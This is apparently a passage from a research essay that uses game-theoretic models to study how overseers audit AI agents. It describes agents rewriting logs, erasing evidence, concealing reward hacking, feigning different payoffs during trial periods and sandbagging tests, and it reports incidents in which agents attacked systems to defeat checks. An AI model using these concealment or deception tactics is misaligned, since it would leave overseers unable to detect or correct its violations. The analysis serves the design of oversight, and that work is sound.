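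Vagueness helps more reliably when the overseer has made a mistake. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example puts all 0.8 audits on the payment. An agent that knows this attacks the unaudited deployment, and the overseer loses 6, whereas an agent that assumes equal coverage attacks the payment, and the overseer loses only 2. Secrecy can therefore protect a badly designed policy, at least until the agent finds the gap. It can also help an overseer whose budget is too small to deter violations, since publishing the exact rate would confirm to the agent that it gains from violations.

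Bluffing about the audit rate is riskier, because agents can check the announcement against the record. An overseer who announces a rate of 1% but audits only 0.1% gets some deterrence at first, but agents that share what they observe will soon discount this announcement and perhaps the next one. AI agents may also have grounds to doubt what an overseer tells them in a prompt. In Anthropic's four internet incidents, for example, the operators had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation.

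For most overseers, the best compromise is probably to announce a minimum audit rate for each class of action, set low enough to meet even in a busy week. The overseer can keep the exact rates above that minimum secret, which limits the damage if it has misjudged where the agent gains most. It can also show agents clean audits after the actions are complete, as evidence that the announcement is true. The overseer needs enough staff to carry out the minimum every time, but it doesn't have to reveal in advance which actions it will audit.

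## Theory: agents that can hide or erase evidence

An audit can take place exactly as planned and still find nothing, because the agent has altered the record that the auditor reads. Most of the models so far treat auditing a violation as the same thing as catching it. If an audit catches a violation only with probability d, Becker's condition for compliance becomes

y × d × p ≥ g,

where y is the audit rate, p the penalty and g the agent's gain. An overseer whose audits find half of all violations needs twice as many audits, or twice the penalty.

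That would be a simple correction if d depended only on the auditors' skill. An agent that can conceal a violation partly chooses d itself. If a method of concealment costs the agent h and leaves a detection probability of d, the overseer needs

y × d × p ≥ g − h

for every method the agent could use, including no concealment at all, where h is zero.

### Why stronger auditing leaves better-hidden violations

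In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model an AI agent that can hide unauthorized actions. The agent's provider first commits to a lottery over evaluators, which are different ways of checking or scoring the work, and sets the penalty and the rest of the training objective. The agent knows the odds of the lottery but not which evaluator will be drawn. It then chooses an authorized or an unauthorized action and, if unauthorized, how much effort to spend on hiding it. It might rewrite a command history, route a step through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs, or present a record of actions it never took. Agents come in different types, so a policy that deters one may not deter another.

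Stronger auditing deters some agents, but it also gives the rest more reason to hide their violations. Suppose the penalty is 20 and an audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. An agent can reduce that to 30% by rewriting its command history, which lowers its payoff by 2. One agent would gain 2.5 from a violation and another would gain 10. At an audit rate of 10%, both violate openly, and the overseer catches each of them 9% of the time. If the overseer doubles the audit rate to 20%, the first agent complies. The second now expects 6.4 from an open violation and 6.8 from a hidden one, so it rewrites its history, and the overseer catches it only 6% of the time. Violations fall by half but detections fall by two-thirds, so an overseer who judged the change by detections would overestimate how well it worked.

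Concealment can itself cause damage, so more frequent audits can increase the harm that each remaining violation does to outsiders. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, Gans and Holden's main case, agents being tested at OpenAI attacked another company's systems, partly to defeat a check they expected.

### When rare audits deter every agent

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can make compliance the best choice for every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out whether it will be audited before it acts, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

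The condition about evidence follows from dividing the inequality above by d, which gives

y × p ≥ (g − h) / d.

The overseer has to plan for whichever method makes the right-hand side largest. For the agent that gains 10, the right-hand side is 10 / 0.9, or about 11, for an open violation and 8 / 0.3, or about 27, for a hidden one. A penalty of 20 would not deter this agent even if the overseer audited every action. With a penalty of 200, an audit rate of just over 13% is enough, and with 2,000, just over 1.3%. As long as the threshold is finite, a larger penalty can substitute for audits, as Becker argued.

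The penalty must be able to exceed the reward. In many training set-ups the worst score is zero, which only takes back what the agent would have gained. In the example, that caps the penalty at 10, well below the threshold of 27. The law cannot fine people more than they own, but the provider of an AI agent writes the training objective and can subtract any number. Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty need not change how the agent ranks its actions.

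Leaks do the most damage to audits that are rare and carry severe penalties. If the agent can learn the draw at a cost of 1 and violates only when no audit is coming, its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − y) − 1, which is positive unless the overseer audits at least 90% of the time. The penalty does not affect this payoff because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that the cost of learning the draw sets a minimum audit rate that no penalty can lower.

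The provider can also train the agent to avoid variable scores. This makes an exploit less attractive if it scores well under one evaluator and badly under another, but it also gives the agent more reason to hide any exploit it still uses. Some finite degree of risk aversion deters the exploit only if the exploit's score under the evaluator that would expose it, minus what the agent loses by hiding it, is lower than the score for authorized work.

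### When the agent can erase the evidence

Suppose the agent that gains 10 can also give up 6 to erase every trace of the violation. It then keeps 4 whatever the audit rate and the penalty, because d is zero and the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. The same is true if giving up 6 lets the agent bring d as close to zero as it likes. According to Gans and Holden, deterrence then has to come from better evidence, from fewer ways to conceal or ways that use up more of the gain, or from a lower net gain.

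Better evidence might be a log on a machine that the agent cannot reach. If erasing the record lowers the agent's payoff by 12 instead of 6, the agent no longer gains from erasing it, and the overseer is back to the finite threshold of 27. The provider can also lower the net gain by rewarding the agent for stopping. A reward of slightly more than 4 makes stopping better for the agent than violating and erasing the evidence. It also roughly halves the threshold for the other methods, from 27 to about 13, so the overseer needs about half as many audits for a given penalty.

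Credit for stopping matters most when a task has no authorized solution. If an agent earns nothing for stopping and loses only the reward when caught, an unauthorized attempt with no other downside can never leave it worse off, and even with 99% detection, one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

An agent that has already broken a rule poses a harder problem. A low fine for disclosed violations would encourage the agent to disclose, but it would also make the original violation more attractive. Gans and Holden show that when no single fine can both encourage disclosure and deter the violation, a separate, scalable penalty for continuing after the breach can do so, provided that it is hard enough for the agent to continue without leaving evidence.

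### How training can select for concealment

The agent in that model understands how the random audits work and plans around them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applies ideas from evolutionary biology to reinforcement learning and reaches similar conclusions without assuming that the agent plans. If a monitor misses some kinds of cheating, penalizing detected cheating doesn't reduce the reward for those kinds, and training can make them more common.

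In Hochberg's model, some tasks have no legitimate solution. On each task the agent can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task is impossible. It receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task honestly or cheats without being detected. Honest work on a solvable task reduces its payoff by e, either kind of cheating reduces it by k, and concealment reduces it by a further c. A monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_overt and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d_concealed.

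Under this penalty, overt cheating pays 1 − d_overt − k and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_concealed − c − k. Concealment therefore pays more whenever

d_overt − d_concealed > c.

On an unsolvable task, honest effort earns nothing and the agent can give up for a payoff of zero. Where concealed cheating is the more profitable kind, the penalty removes cheating only if

d_concealed > 1 − c − k.

The paper's numerical example sets e = 0.05, k = 0.01 and c = 0.02, and assumes the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Concealment lowers the probability of detection by 0.8, which is 40 times the cost of concealment. To eliminate cheating on unsolvable tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating.

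An agent that is unsure whether it can solve a task conceals whenever it puts the chance that the task is unsolvable above about 8%. An agent that judges its own abilities poorly would therefore cheat on many tasks it could have completed honestly.

A developer would not see any of this from the monitor's figures. In a simulation where 30% of tasks were unsolvable, the monitor flagged 29% of episodes before the penalty and 3% after it. By then the agent was cheating and concealing it on nearly every unsolvable task, or about 30% of episodes.

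Penalizing only some detected cheating makes matters worse. In the numerical case, if the developer penalizes between 2.5% and 20% of detected cheating, concealed cheating becomes the agent's best action even on tasks it knows it can solve. At 10%, concealed cheating yields 0.96, honest work 0.95 and overt cheating 0.90. A company that audits a small sample of flagged outputs, and can only cancel the reward, could therefore teach concealment more than it restores honest work.

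A fine on top of the lost reward deters concealed cheating only if it exceeds 8.7 times the reward. This agrees with Gans and Holden's threshold. Dividing the net gain from concealed cheating (0.97 times the reward) by the detection rate (0.1) gives a total penalty of 9.7 times the reward, of which the lost reward is 1 and the fine is 8.7. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest episodes, the fine must exceed 17.4 times the reward. If it flags honest episodes as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine deters concealed cheating.

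Using several monitors helps if they miss different instances of cheating. Three independent monitors that each catch 10% of concealed cheating lower its payoff from 0.87 to 0.70. But if more than 3% of concealed cheating is invisible to all of them, the agent still gains by cheating on unsolvable tasks, however many monitors the developer adds.

### Penalties, lost rewards and payment for honest reports

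Hochberg compares the penalty with two other responses. The developer can repair the flaw that the cheating exploits, which removes the reward for all cheating, detected or not. Or it can keep the penalty and also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible, while checking a share of the reports and giving no reward for false ones. The table gives the payoffs in the numerical case, with a reward of 1 for a report and 20% of reports checked.

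| Action | No response | Penalty | No reward for cheating | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| False report on a solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| True report on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

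All three responses restore honest work on tasks the agent knows it can solve, but on unsolvable tasks the penalty leaves concealed cheating as the best choice.

Removing the reward for cheating is the cleanest remedy, because the agent then has no reward to protect by hiding what it did. Cheating still declines only slowly, since each attempt lowers the agent's payoff by just 0.01. The larger problem is that developers can repair only the flaws they know about. Exploits that no monitor has revealed are still rewarded, so repeated repairs may also favour the cheating that is hardest to see.

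Paying an agent to report unsolvable tasks stops it from cheating on them if the payment exceeds 0.87, the payoff of concealed cheating. At a payment of 1, the developer must check more than 5% of reports, or the agent will claim that solvable tasks are impossible. The checking rate is harder to set when the agent is unsure whether a task is solvable. If the developer checks 20% of reports, an agent that puts the chance of an unsolvable task between about 8% and 35% still prefers to cheat, because it could lose the payment for an honest mistake. Checking 14% removes concealment in this example, but the agent then reports every task that it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable, including some it could have solved. The developer could not calculate the 14% rate from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

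The timing of the reward for reporting also matters. Hochberg trained a single small network on both kinds of task. When the reward was introduced together with the penalty, concealed cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs. Most tasks were solvable, and reporting on those earned less than honest work, so training probably made the network less inclined to report on any task. When Hochberg introduced the reward before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports. According to Hochberg, OpenAI has announced that its graders will reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These simulations are a reason to introduce such rewards early.

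The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which small open models wrote code under penalties from probes, which are classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Low probe scores were poor evidence of good code. Of 119 runs that ended with low scores, 75 still had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the share of visible tests passed and the share of all tests passed. But stronger penalties were associated with fewer large failures: gaps above 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest one. These data do not show that penalties increased concealment, and they do not measure the costs and beliefs in the theoretical model.

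### What a record must satisfy

Both models take the probability that evidence survives as given. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which records an auditor needs to reach any finding. A claim such as "a person approves every external email" is auditable only if someone specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided.

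In the paper's constructed example, a firm's agent sends documents by email. Before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must have approved a permission that covers the email and names the recipient and the exact file. An authorization server stores these permissions, and a mail gateway logs each delivery. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation click in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission. That email alone contradicts the claim that every email met the policy.

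Supporting the claim that every email complied takes much more evidence. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both sent with permission. Those may be the only emails it sent, or it may have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so no sound rule can use it to conclude that every email complied. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that records written only by the audited party can never support such a claim. The auditor needs evidence that would reveal any missing action, such as the gateway's log. Evidence of approval must also come from an independent record that identifies what the person approved.

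Signatures and hash chains do not reveal that an agent left out an entry. A signature shows who supplied an entry. A hash chain links each entry to the one before, and can expose later edits if an outside party holds a copy of a checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over a log that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

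If the agent faces no penalty when missing records make the verdict undecidable, it can avoid punishment by erasing them. An overseer could treat an unexplained gap between the gateway's log and the agent's log as itself a violation, so that erasure also leaves evidence. This should apply only to records that the agent controls. In another part of the email example, the server's log disappears in a storage migration, and it would be a mistake to penalize the agent for that.

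The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and out of the agent's reach, which may be hard to guarantee. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) rates ordinary provider logs as weak evidence because an operator with access to the host machine can rewrite them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that overseers should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. Rein also finds that current AI systems conceal misbehaviour rather badly, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs.

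### How far the results depend on the agent

The proof by Zhao and colleagues needs no assumption about what the agent wants, because it concerns what an auditor can infer from a given set of records. In the other two models, more auditing is not enough when concealment is easy, and paying the agent to stop or report can succeed where penalties fail. But the two models differ in how they assume an agent responds to penalties.

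Gans and Holden's agent responds to the audits it expects, so the overseer's description of its audits matters as much as the audits themselves. In *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the July incident, the agent's decision to attack a check depends only on its belief that the check exists. If the documentation describes a check that the grader does not run, the agent conceals as much as it would under a real audit, but the overseer detects nothing.

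Hochberg's agent responds only to penalties applied during training, so rare, severe penalties work poorly on it. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. With the expected penalty held constant, each tenfold increase in audit probability raised their model's win rate against its starting version by about four percentage points. Learning only from experience can also delay concealment. In Hochberg's simulations with the simplest training method, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it started at 1% of behaviour, and after 18,450 when it started at 0.1%. So a penalty could appear to work for a whole training run but fail in a longer one.

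Both models also assume that the effort of concealment lowers the agent's payoff. If an agent hides its actions with the provider's computing power and the training objective does not count that effort, h and c are zero. Any difference in detection rates then favours concealment. If the agent can also erase all the evidence, the payment for stopping must match the full gain from the violation.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so penalties no longer select for any behavior. Selection resumes if the developer trains on audit findings or uses them to choose which version to release. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change an output's training reward when its misalignment monitors flag it, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitors. This keeps the monitors informative but means they do not deter misbehavior during training.

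A developer that does use penalties can keep a separate monitor out of training and version selection, then compare its flags with those of the training monitor. If the two have equal error rates on everything except concealed cheating, a persistent difference in how often they flag episodes indicates concealment. In Hochberg's numerical example, about 50 episodes would usually be enough to reveal the difference if the separate monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating, and about 180 if it catches 30%. The test fails if whatever fools one monitor also fools the other, so the separate monitor should rely on different evidence, such as the results of hidden tests instead of the agent's reasoning.

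## Theory: when the overseer's model of the agent is wrong

The best coverage in a security game depends on what the agent gains from each violation and on how it chooses between them. An overseer has to estimate both, and errors can increase the overseer's losses. In the earlier example with a payment, a deployment and an export, the overseer expected to lose 2.68 per period because it had made all three violations equally attractive and assumed that the agent would pick the export. If the agent's true gain from a payment violation is 14 instead of 10, that violation is worth 3.94 to the agent and each of the others is worth 1.61, so the agent picks the payment and the overseer loses 5.81. An overseer who had known the true gain would have audited payments more and lost 2.80.

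### Unknown payoffs

In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia describe three ways to handle unknown payoffs: put a probability on each possible game, assume the payoffs lie within known intervals, or learn from the agent's behaviour.

If the overseer can assign probabilities to the agent's possible gains, it minimizes its average loss. Planning for a gain of 14 adds only 0.12 to its loss if the gain is really 10, while planning for 10 adds 3 if the gain is really 14. The overseer should therefore plan for 14 if it thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the gain is 14.

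Intervals for the agent's gains require less knowledge. The overseer treats a violation as possible unless another is certainly better for the agent, then minimizes the largest loss from any possible violation. If only the payment gain is uncertain, somewhere between 10 and 14, the overseer should again plan for 14. If all three gains could be 2 higher or lower than estimated, the overseer can no longer be sure of steering the agent to the export. Its best coverage is then 0.50 for the payment, 0.30 for the deployment and none for the export. This rules out a violation at the payment, because it is worth at most 1 to the agent and a violation at the export is worth at least 1. A violation at the deployment remains possible, and the overseer could lose 4.2.

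An overseer who knows nothing about the agent's payoffs can use a maximin policy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. In the example, this gives the same coverage as planning for a penalty of zero (0.55, 0.25 and 0), and the overseer loses at most 4.5 from any violation. The intervals in the previous paragraph improved that guarantee by only 0.3, so knowing the payoffs roughly may help little.

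An overseer that uses maximin can be too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst agent even when a slightly different policy would do much better against a likelier one. Minimax regret is a compromise in which the overseer chooses the coverage whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the overseer's loss minus the loss it would have had with the best policy for the agent it actually faced. Suppose the overseer is unsure whether penalties affect the agent. The lowest possible loss is 2.68 if they do and 4.5 if they don't. Coverage of 0.53, 0.23 and 0.04 gives losses of 2.88 and 4.70 in these two cases, so the regret is about 0.20 either way. The original coverage has no regret if penalties affect the agent and a regret of 1.31 if they don't.

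These remedies seem to sacrifice little here because the violations that tempt the agent most also do the most damage. When the agent's gains don't line up with the damage, ignoring them leads to larger losses. If the agent gained 1 from a payment violation, 2 from a deployment and 5 from an export, an overseer who knew this could deter every violation with 0.59 audits per period. The maximin overseer would use 0.8 audits per period, leave exports unaudited and lose 3 every period.

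### Agents that choose imperfectly

Even an overseer that knows the agent's payoffs may be wrong to assume that the agent always picks its best option. A language model usually samples its outputs at random, so it may break a rule in one run and not in the next, even when the task is identical.

Quantal response, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed in the 1990s, makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability that the agent picks violation t is

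q(t) = exp(λ × A(t)) / Σ exp(λ × A(j)),

where A(t) is its expected payoff from that violation and the sum runs over all the violations j. The parameter λ measures how precisely the agent chooses. At zero it picks every option equally often, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response.

The standard policy works badly against such an agent. It makes all three violations worth 1.61 to the agent, so a quantal responder picks each a third of the time, however precise the responder is, and the overseer loses 4.28 instead of 2.68. The earlier remedy, moving one percentage point of coverage away from the export, barely helps. With λ at 1, the agent picks the export 38% of the time and the overseer loses 4.15. The best coverage against this agent is about 0.49, 0.31 and 0, for a loss of 3.24.

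Subjective-utility quantal response, which Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, also drops the assumption that the agent calculates expected payoffs. It replaces λ × A(t) with a weighted sum,

S(t) = w₁ × c_t + w₂ × A_u(t) + w₃ × A_c(t),

where c_t is the coverage, A_u(t) the agent's payoff if no audit takes place and A_c(t) its payoff if one does. The weights come from observed choices. An agent with w₁ at −10 and w₂ at 0.5, for example, would respond to the original coverage by picking the payment 44% of the time, and the overseer would lose 4.49. (The third weight makes no difference here because the payoff from an audited violation is −10 everywhere.)

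A developer can estimate λ or the weights from repeated test runs, but the estimate describes the agent only as it was during those runs. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes existing models for ignoring how adversaries adapt after their attacks succeed or fail.

Robust methods avoid estimating a full model of the agent's choices. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes one called COBRA, which assumes that the agent might pick any option worth within ε of its best one, and limits the overseer's loss if the agent picks the worst of these for the overseer. With ε at 1, the overseer must make the export better for the agent than either alternative by at least 1. Coverage of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.06 does this, and the loss is 2.82 if the agent picks the export. The guarantee gets worse as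 ε grows, sometimes suddenly. Up to an ε of about 2.3, the overseer can keep its loss to 3. Just beyond that, it has too few audits to rule out the deployment, and the lowest limit it can guarantee jumps to 4.

COBRA can also model an agent that has seen too little to know the coverage. In this model, the agent starts out believing that coverage is equal everywhere and moves only part of the way towards the truth. If it moves halfway in the example, it underestimates the coverage of payments and picks the payment, and the overseer loses 5.81. Even with the best coverage against this agent, the overseer loses 4.49, almost as much as with maximin, because the threat of an audit has little effect on an agent that only half believes it.

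MATCH, from Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaces COBRA's sharp boundary with a sliding scale. If t* is the violation that the overseer expects, the coverage must satisfy

O(t*) − O(t) ≤ β × (A(t*) − A(t))

for every other violation t, where O is the overseer's expected payoff. With β at 1, a deviation by the agent never costs the overseer more than it costs the agent. Small mistakes can therefore do only small damage, while the overseer accepts more damage from mistakes that are so bad for the agent that they should be rare. In the example this gives coverage of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.03 and a loss of 2.92.

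The table shows the overseer's losses against five agents: the one it expected, one that gains 14 from a payment violation, one that penalties do not affect, a quantal responder with λ = 1, and one that picks at random.

| Policy | Coverage | As expected | Gain of 14 | No effect of penalty | Quantal response | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.42, 0.27, 0.11 | 2.68 | 5.81 | 5.81 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
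| COBRA, ε = 1 | 0.44, 0.30, 0.06 | 2.82 | 5.60 | 5.60 | 3.70 | 4.21 |
| Minimax regret | 0.53, 0.23, 0.04 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 4.70 | 3.71 | 4.07 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.03 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 5.19 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Best reply to quantal response | 0.49, 0.31, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.10 | 3.24 | 4.08 |
| Maximin | 0.55, 0.25, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.42 | 4.00 |

Each robust policy loses at most 0.32 more than the original policy when the original model is right, and most reduce the loss by several times that amount when it is wrong. COBRA does not do so against the agent that gains 14, because an error of that size exceeds the margin of 1. All six policies audit payments most, so an overseer who gets the order of priorities right can probably tolerate uncertainty about the exact figures. But the agents in the table follow the formulas that define them, and a real AI model may fail in a way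 that none of them describes.

### Why the best policy rests on a tie

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium does badly in most columns of the table because it leaves the agent indifferent between violations that harm the overseer to very different degrees. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this weakness is typical of Stackelberg games. It calls an equilibrium unstable if the agent has another best response that would leave the overseer worse off. If both sides' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single best commitment, which is unstable if it is randomized and stable if it is a fixed choice.

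The reason is geometric. Each response by the agent is best against a region of the overseer's policies. Within a region, the overseer's payoff is linear in its policy, so the best policy lies at a corner. If the policy at that corner is randomized, it lies on the border with another region, where the agent is indifferent between two responses. The equilibrium is then stable only if the overseer values both responses equally, which has probability zero when payoffs are random.

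In one of their examples, each side has two choices. In audit terms, the overseer reads one of two logs, and the agent gains 1 if it breaks a rule in the log the overseer doesn't read. If the overseer does best by reading each log half the time, the agent is indifferent between the two logs. The equilibrium is stable only if violations in the two logs are, on average, exactly equally harmful.

The loss from an unfavourable tie is also unlikely to be small. When the overseer's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best policy is randomized and that a tie could lower the overseer's payoff by no more than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. In the worked example, the possible loss is 3.13.

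This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result that in almost all games the overseer can get as close as it likes to the payoff from a favourable tie by moving slightly away from the tie. Bulinski and colleagues object that an overseer who stays very close to the tie is vulnerable to small mistakes by the agent. They also point out that in security games with extra constraints on how the defender can use its resources, a small move may not be enough to break the tie in the defender's favour.

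The right margin depends on how precisely the agent chooses. In Kroer's inspection game, an audit rate of 11% is enough to make a perfectly rational agent comply, but at that rate a violation lowers the agent's expected payoff by only 0.1. A quantal responder with λ = 1 would still violate 47% of the time, and the overseer's average payoff would be −4.60 instead of −0.11. The overseer's best audit rate against this agent is about 53%, which gives an average payoff of −0.63. Against an agent ten times as precise, the best rate is about 17%, which gives an average payoff of −0.18. An overseer that audits at or just above the theoretical threshold may therefore get very little deterrence.

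The theorem is less informative about security games than its generality suggests, because their payoffs are far from random: they depend only on which target the agent attacks and whether it is covered. For example, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. Still, *Pure or Unstable* recommends choosing policies by pessimistic or robust criteria when ties cannot be resolved reliably, and this advice fits the worked example well.

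### Agents that imitate a different type

An overseer who doesn't know the agent's payoffs could try to learn them. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* gives an algorithm that starts with no information about the attacker, tries different randomized policies and infers the attacker's priorities from its responses. This works only if the attacker's responses reflect its true priorities.

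*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) and *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) study an attacker that consistently behaves as if it had different payoffs. Both papers find that the attacker's best deception leads the defender to adopt a maximin policy, whatever the attacker's true payoffs are. The defender learns nothing useful, since it could have computed that policy without observing the attacker.

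In an example from Gan and colleagues, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and nothing if the guard is there. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. On average, the defender loses 1/4 and the attacker gains 3/4. If the attacker acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender covers each target with probability 1/2. The attacker still attacks A, but now gains 3/2 on average, while the defender loses 1/2.

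The three-target example in Nguyen and Xu shows a larger shift. An honest attacker faces coverage of 1/3 at every target, and each side gets a payoff of 1/3. Deception moves the defender's coverage to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker then attacks the unguarded third target and gets 1, while the defender gets 0.

The result is maximin because a learning defender moves coverage towards any target where it expects an attack and where an attack would hurt it most. The attacker can therefore keep coverage low only at a target where an attack leaves the defender no worse off than an attack on any other covered target would. Among the outcomes that meet this condition, the attacker prefers the one with the least protection for its chosen target, which is also the worst for the defender.

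In the payment example, an agent could pretend that penalties don't affect it and that an export violation is worth 4.5. The overseer would adopt the maximin coverage of 0.55, 0.25 and 0. The agent would then gain 3 from an unaudited export instead of 1.61, and the overseer would lose 3 instead of 2.68. The overseer's extra loss is modest because the agent has to keep up the pretence and the maximin policy limits the damage.

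Both papers assume that the agent never stops pretending. An AI agent that behaves well only while the overseer is setting its audit rates could do more harm. Suppose that during a trial period it acts as though its gains were 5, 3 and 1.5, half their true size. The overseer concludes that coverage of 0.33, 0.23 and 0.13 is enough to deter every violation, and saves about a tenth of an audit per period. Once the rates are fixed, the agent starts committing violations on payments, and the overseer loses 6.67 per period. Gan and colleagues leave such a switch out of their model because it would alert the defender. That offers some protection when violations are small and visible, but little if the first one does irreversible damage or goes undetected.

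An overseer can reduce the gain from imitation by deciding in advance how it will respond to what it learns. In the two-target example, the defender could commit to covering B with probability 0.49 whenever the learning algorithm recommends 0.50 for each target. An attacker that pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretense, and it gains only about 0.5, compared with 0.75 if it were honest. More generally, the defender chooses a rule that assigns a coverage to each type it might learn. Gan and colleagues measure a rule by the worst ratio, over all types, of the defender's payoff to its payoff against an honest attacker of the same type. When the number of possible types is finite, they can compute the best rule quickly, and under it every type does best by being honest.

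They also propose a simpler rule for cases with too many types to list. The defender keeps the learned coverage but breaks ties among the attacker's equally good targets at random, giving each some chance of being chosen and favoring those that suit the defender. An honest attacker loses nothing, since it values all those targets equally, but an imitator may have to attack a target it does not want.

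In simulations with 100 possible types, 50 targets and 10 resources, the deception made almost no difference when the types were drawn at random. When the researchers added a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the defender lost substantially by ignoring the deception, because every attacker wanted to imitate that type. The best rule recovered most of that loss. Nguyen and Xu averaged 250 random games per setting and found that the defender lost more as the attacker gained room to lie about its payoffs. In both sets of simulations the researchers programmed the attackers to find the best possible lie, so the results show how much deception could hurt the defender but not whether any AI model would attempt it.

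Deception also hurts the agent, since it must choose worse options while it pretends. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) uses this against agents that care less about later payoffs than immediate ones. If the overseer reacts slowly to new observations, the reward for misleading it arrives late, and an impatient agent has little reason to try. However, the overseer also learns more slowly. It can instead use interval or maximin methods, which don't depend on the agent's behaviour. Gan and colleagues note that these methods are immune to manipulation but produce weaker policies.

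### Agents that hide what they can do

An overseer may also misjudge an agent's capabilities, and a capable agent can contribute to this error by deliberately underperforming on tests, known as sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. Its central assumption is that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. In the model, the overseer decides how much freedom to give the agent after observing evidence such as test scores, requests for approval and the agent's record during a probation period. The paper treats all such evidence as a report that the agent may distort.

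In the sandbagging example, the right action is a random number θ between 0 and 1, and the overseer's loss is the squared distance between θ and the agent's action. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and cannot go above its capability c. The overseer sets a cap on the action, which could represent a spending limit. If the overseer knows the bias and it is at most one half, the best cap is the lower of 1 − b and c, so more biased agents get tighter limits.

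Whether testing helps depends on how bias and capability are related. Suppose a weak agent has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.5, while a strong agent has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.1. The overseer wants to cap the weak agent at 0.5 and the strong one at 0.9. The weak agent would like the higher cap but can't pass the harder test, and the strong agent has no reason to hide its ability, so testing works as well as knowing each agent's type. If the biases are swapped, the overseer wants a cap of 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.5 for the strong one. The strong agent can then get the looser cap by failing the test on purpose.

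Bergemann and colleagues prove the general result for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, testing gives the overseer the same payoff as full information. If bias rises with capability, testing doesn't help, and the overseer's best policy is to apply one cap to every agent. When bias rises over some ranges of capability and falls over others, the best policy gives some groups of agents the same cap and relaxes it for those that can prove they are capable enough to belong to a well-aligned group.

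The same reasoning should apply to audit rates. An overseer who audits highly capable agents more often gives them a reason to appear weak. Auditing them less often avoids this problem, but it is sensible only if more capable agents are also better aligned, and the model treats that relationship as known. Nobody has established it for AI systems in general, so an overseer who is unsure has a good reason to set a minimum audit rate that no test result can lower.

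An agent can fake a good record even more easily than a low test score if the record requires no special ability. In a second example from Bergemann and colleagues, all agents are equally capable and differ only in bias, so each can imitate any other. If the agent can act freely, the overseer's expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the overseer's beliefs about that bias. A known bias of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is the same but the loss doubles to 0.08. The best single cap falls from 0.80 to about 0.72, so uncertainty about the agent's bias restricts even an unbiased agent.

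An agent can sandbag without understanding its situation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that repeated selection can also produce sandbagging, much as it favours concealment in Hochberg's model.

### Learning over many rounds

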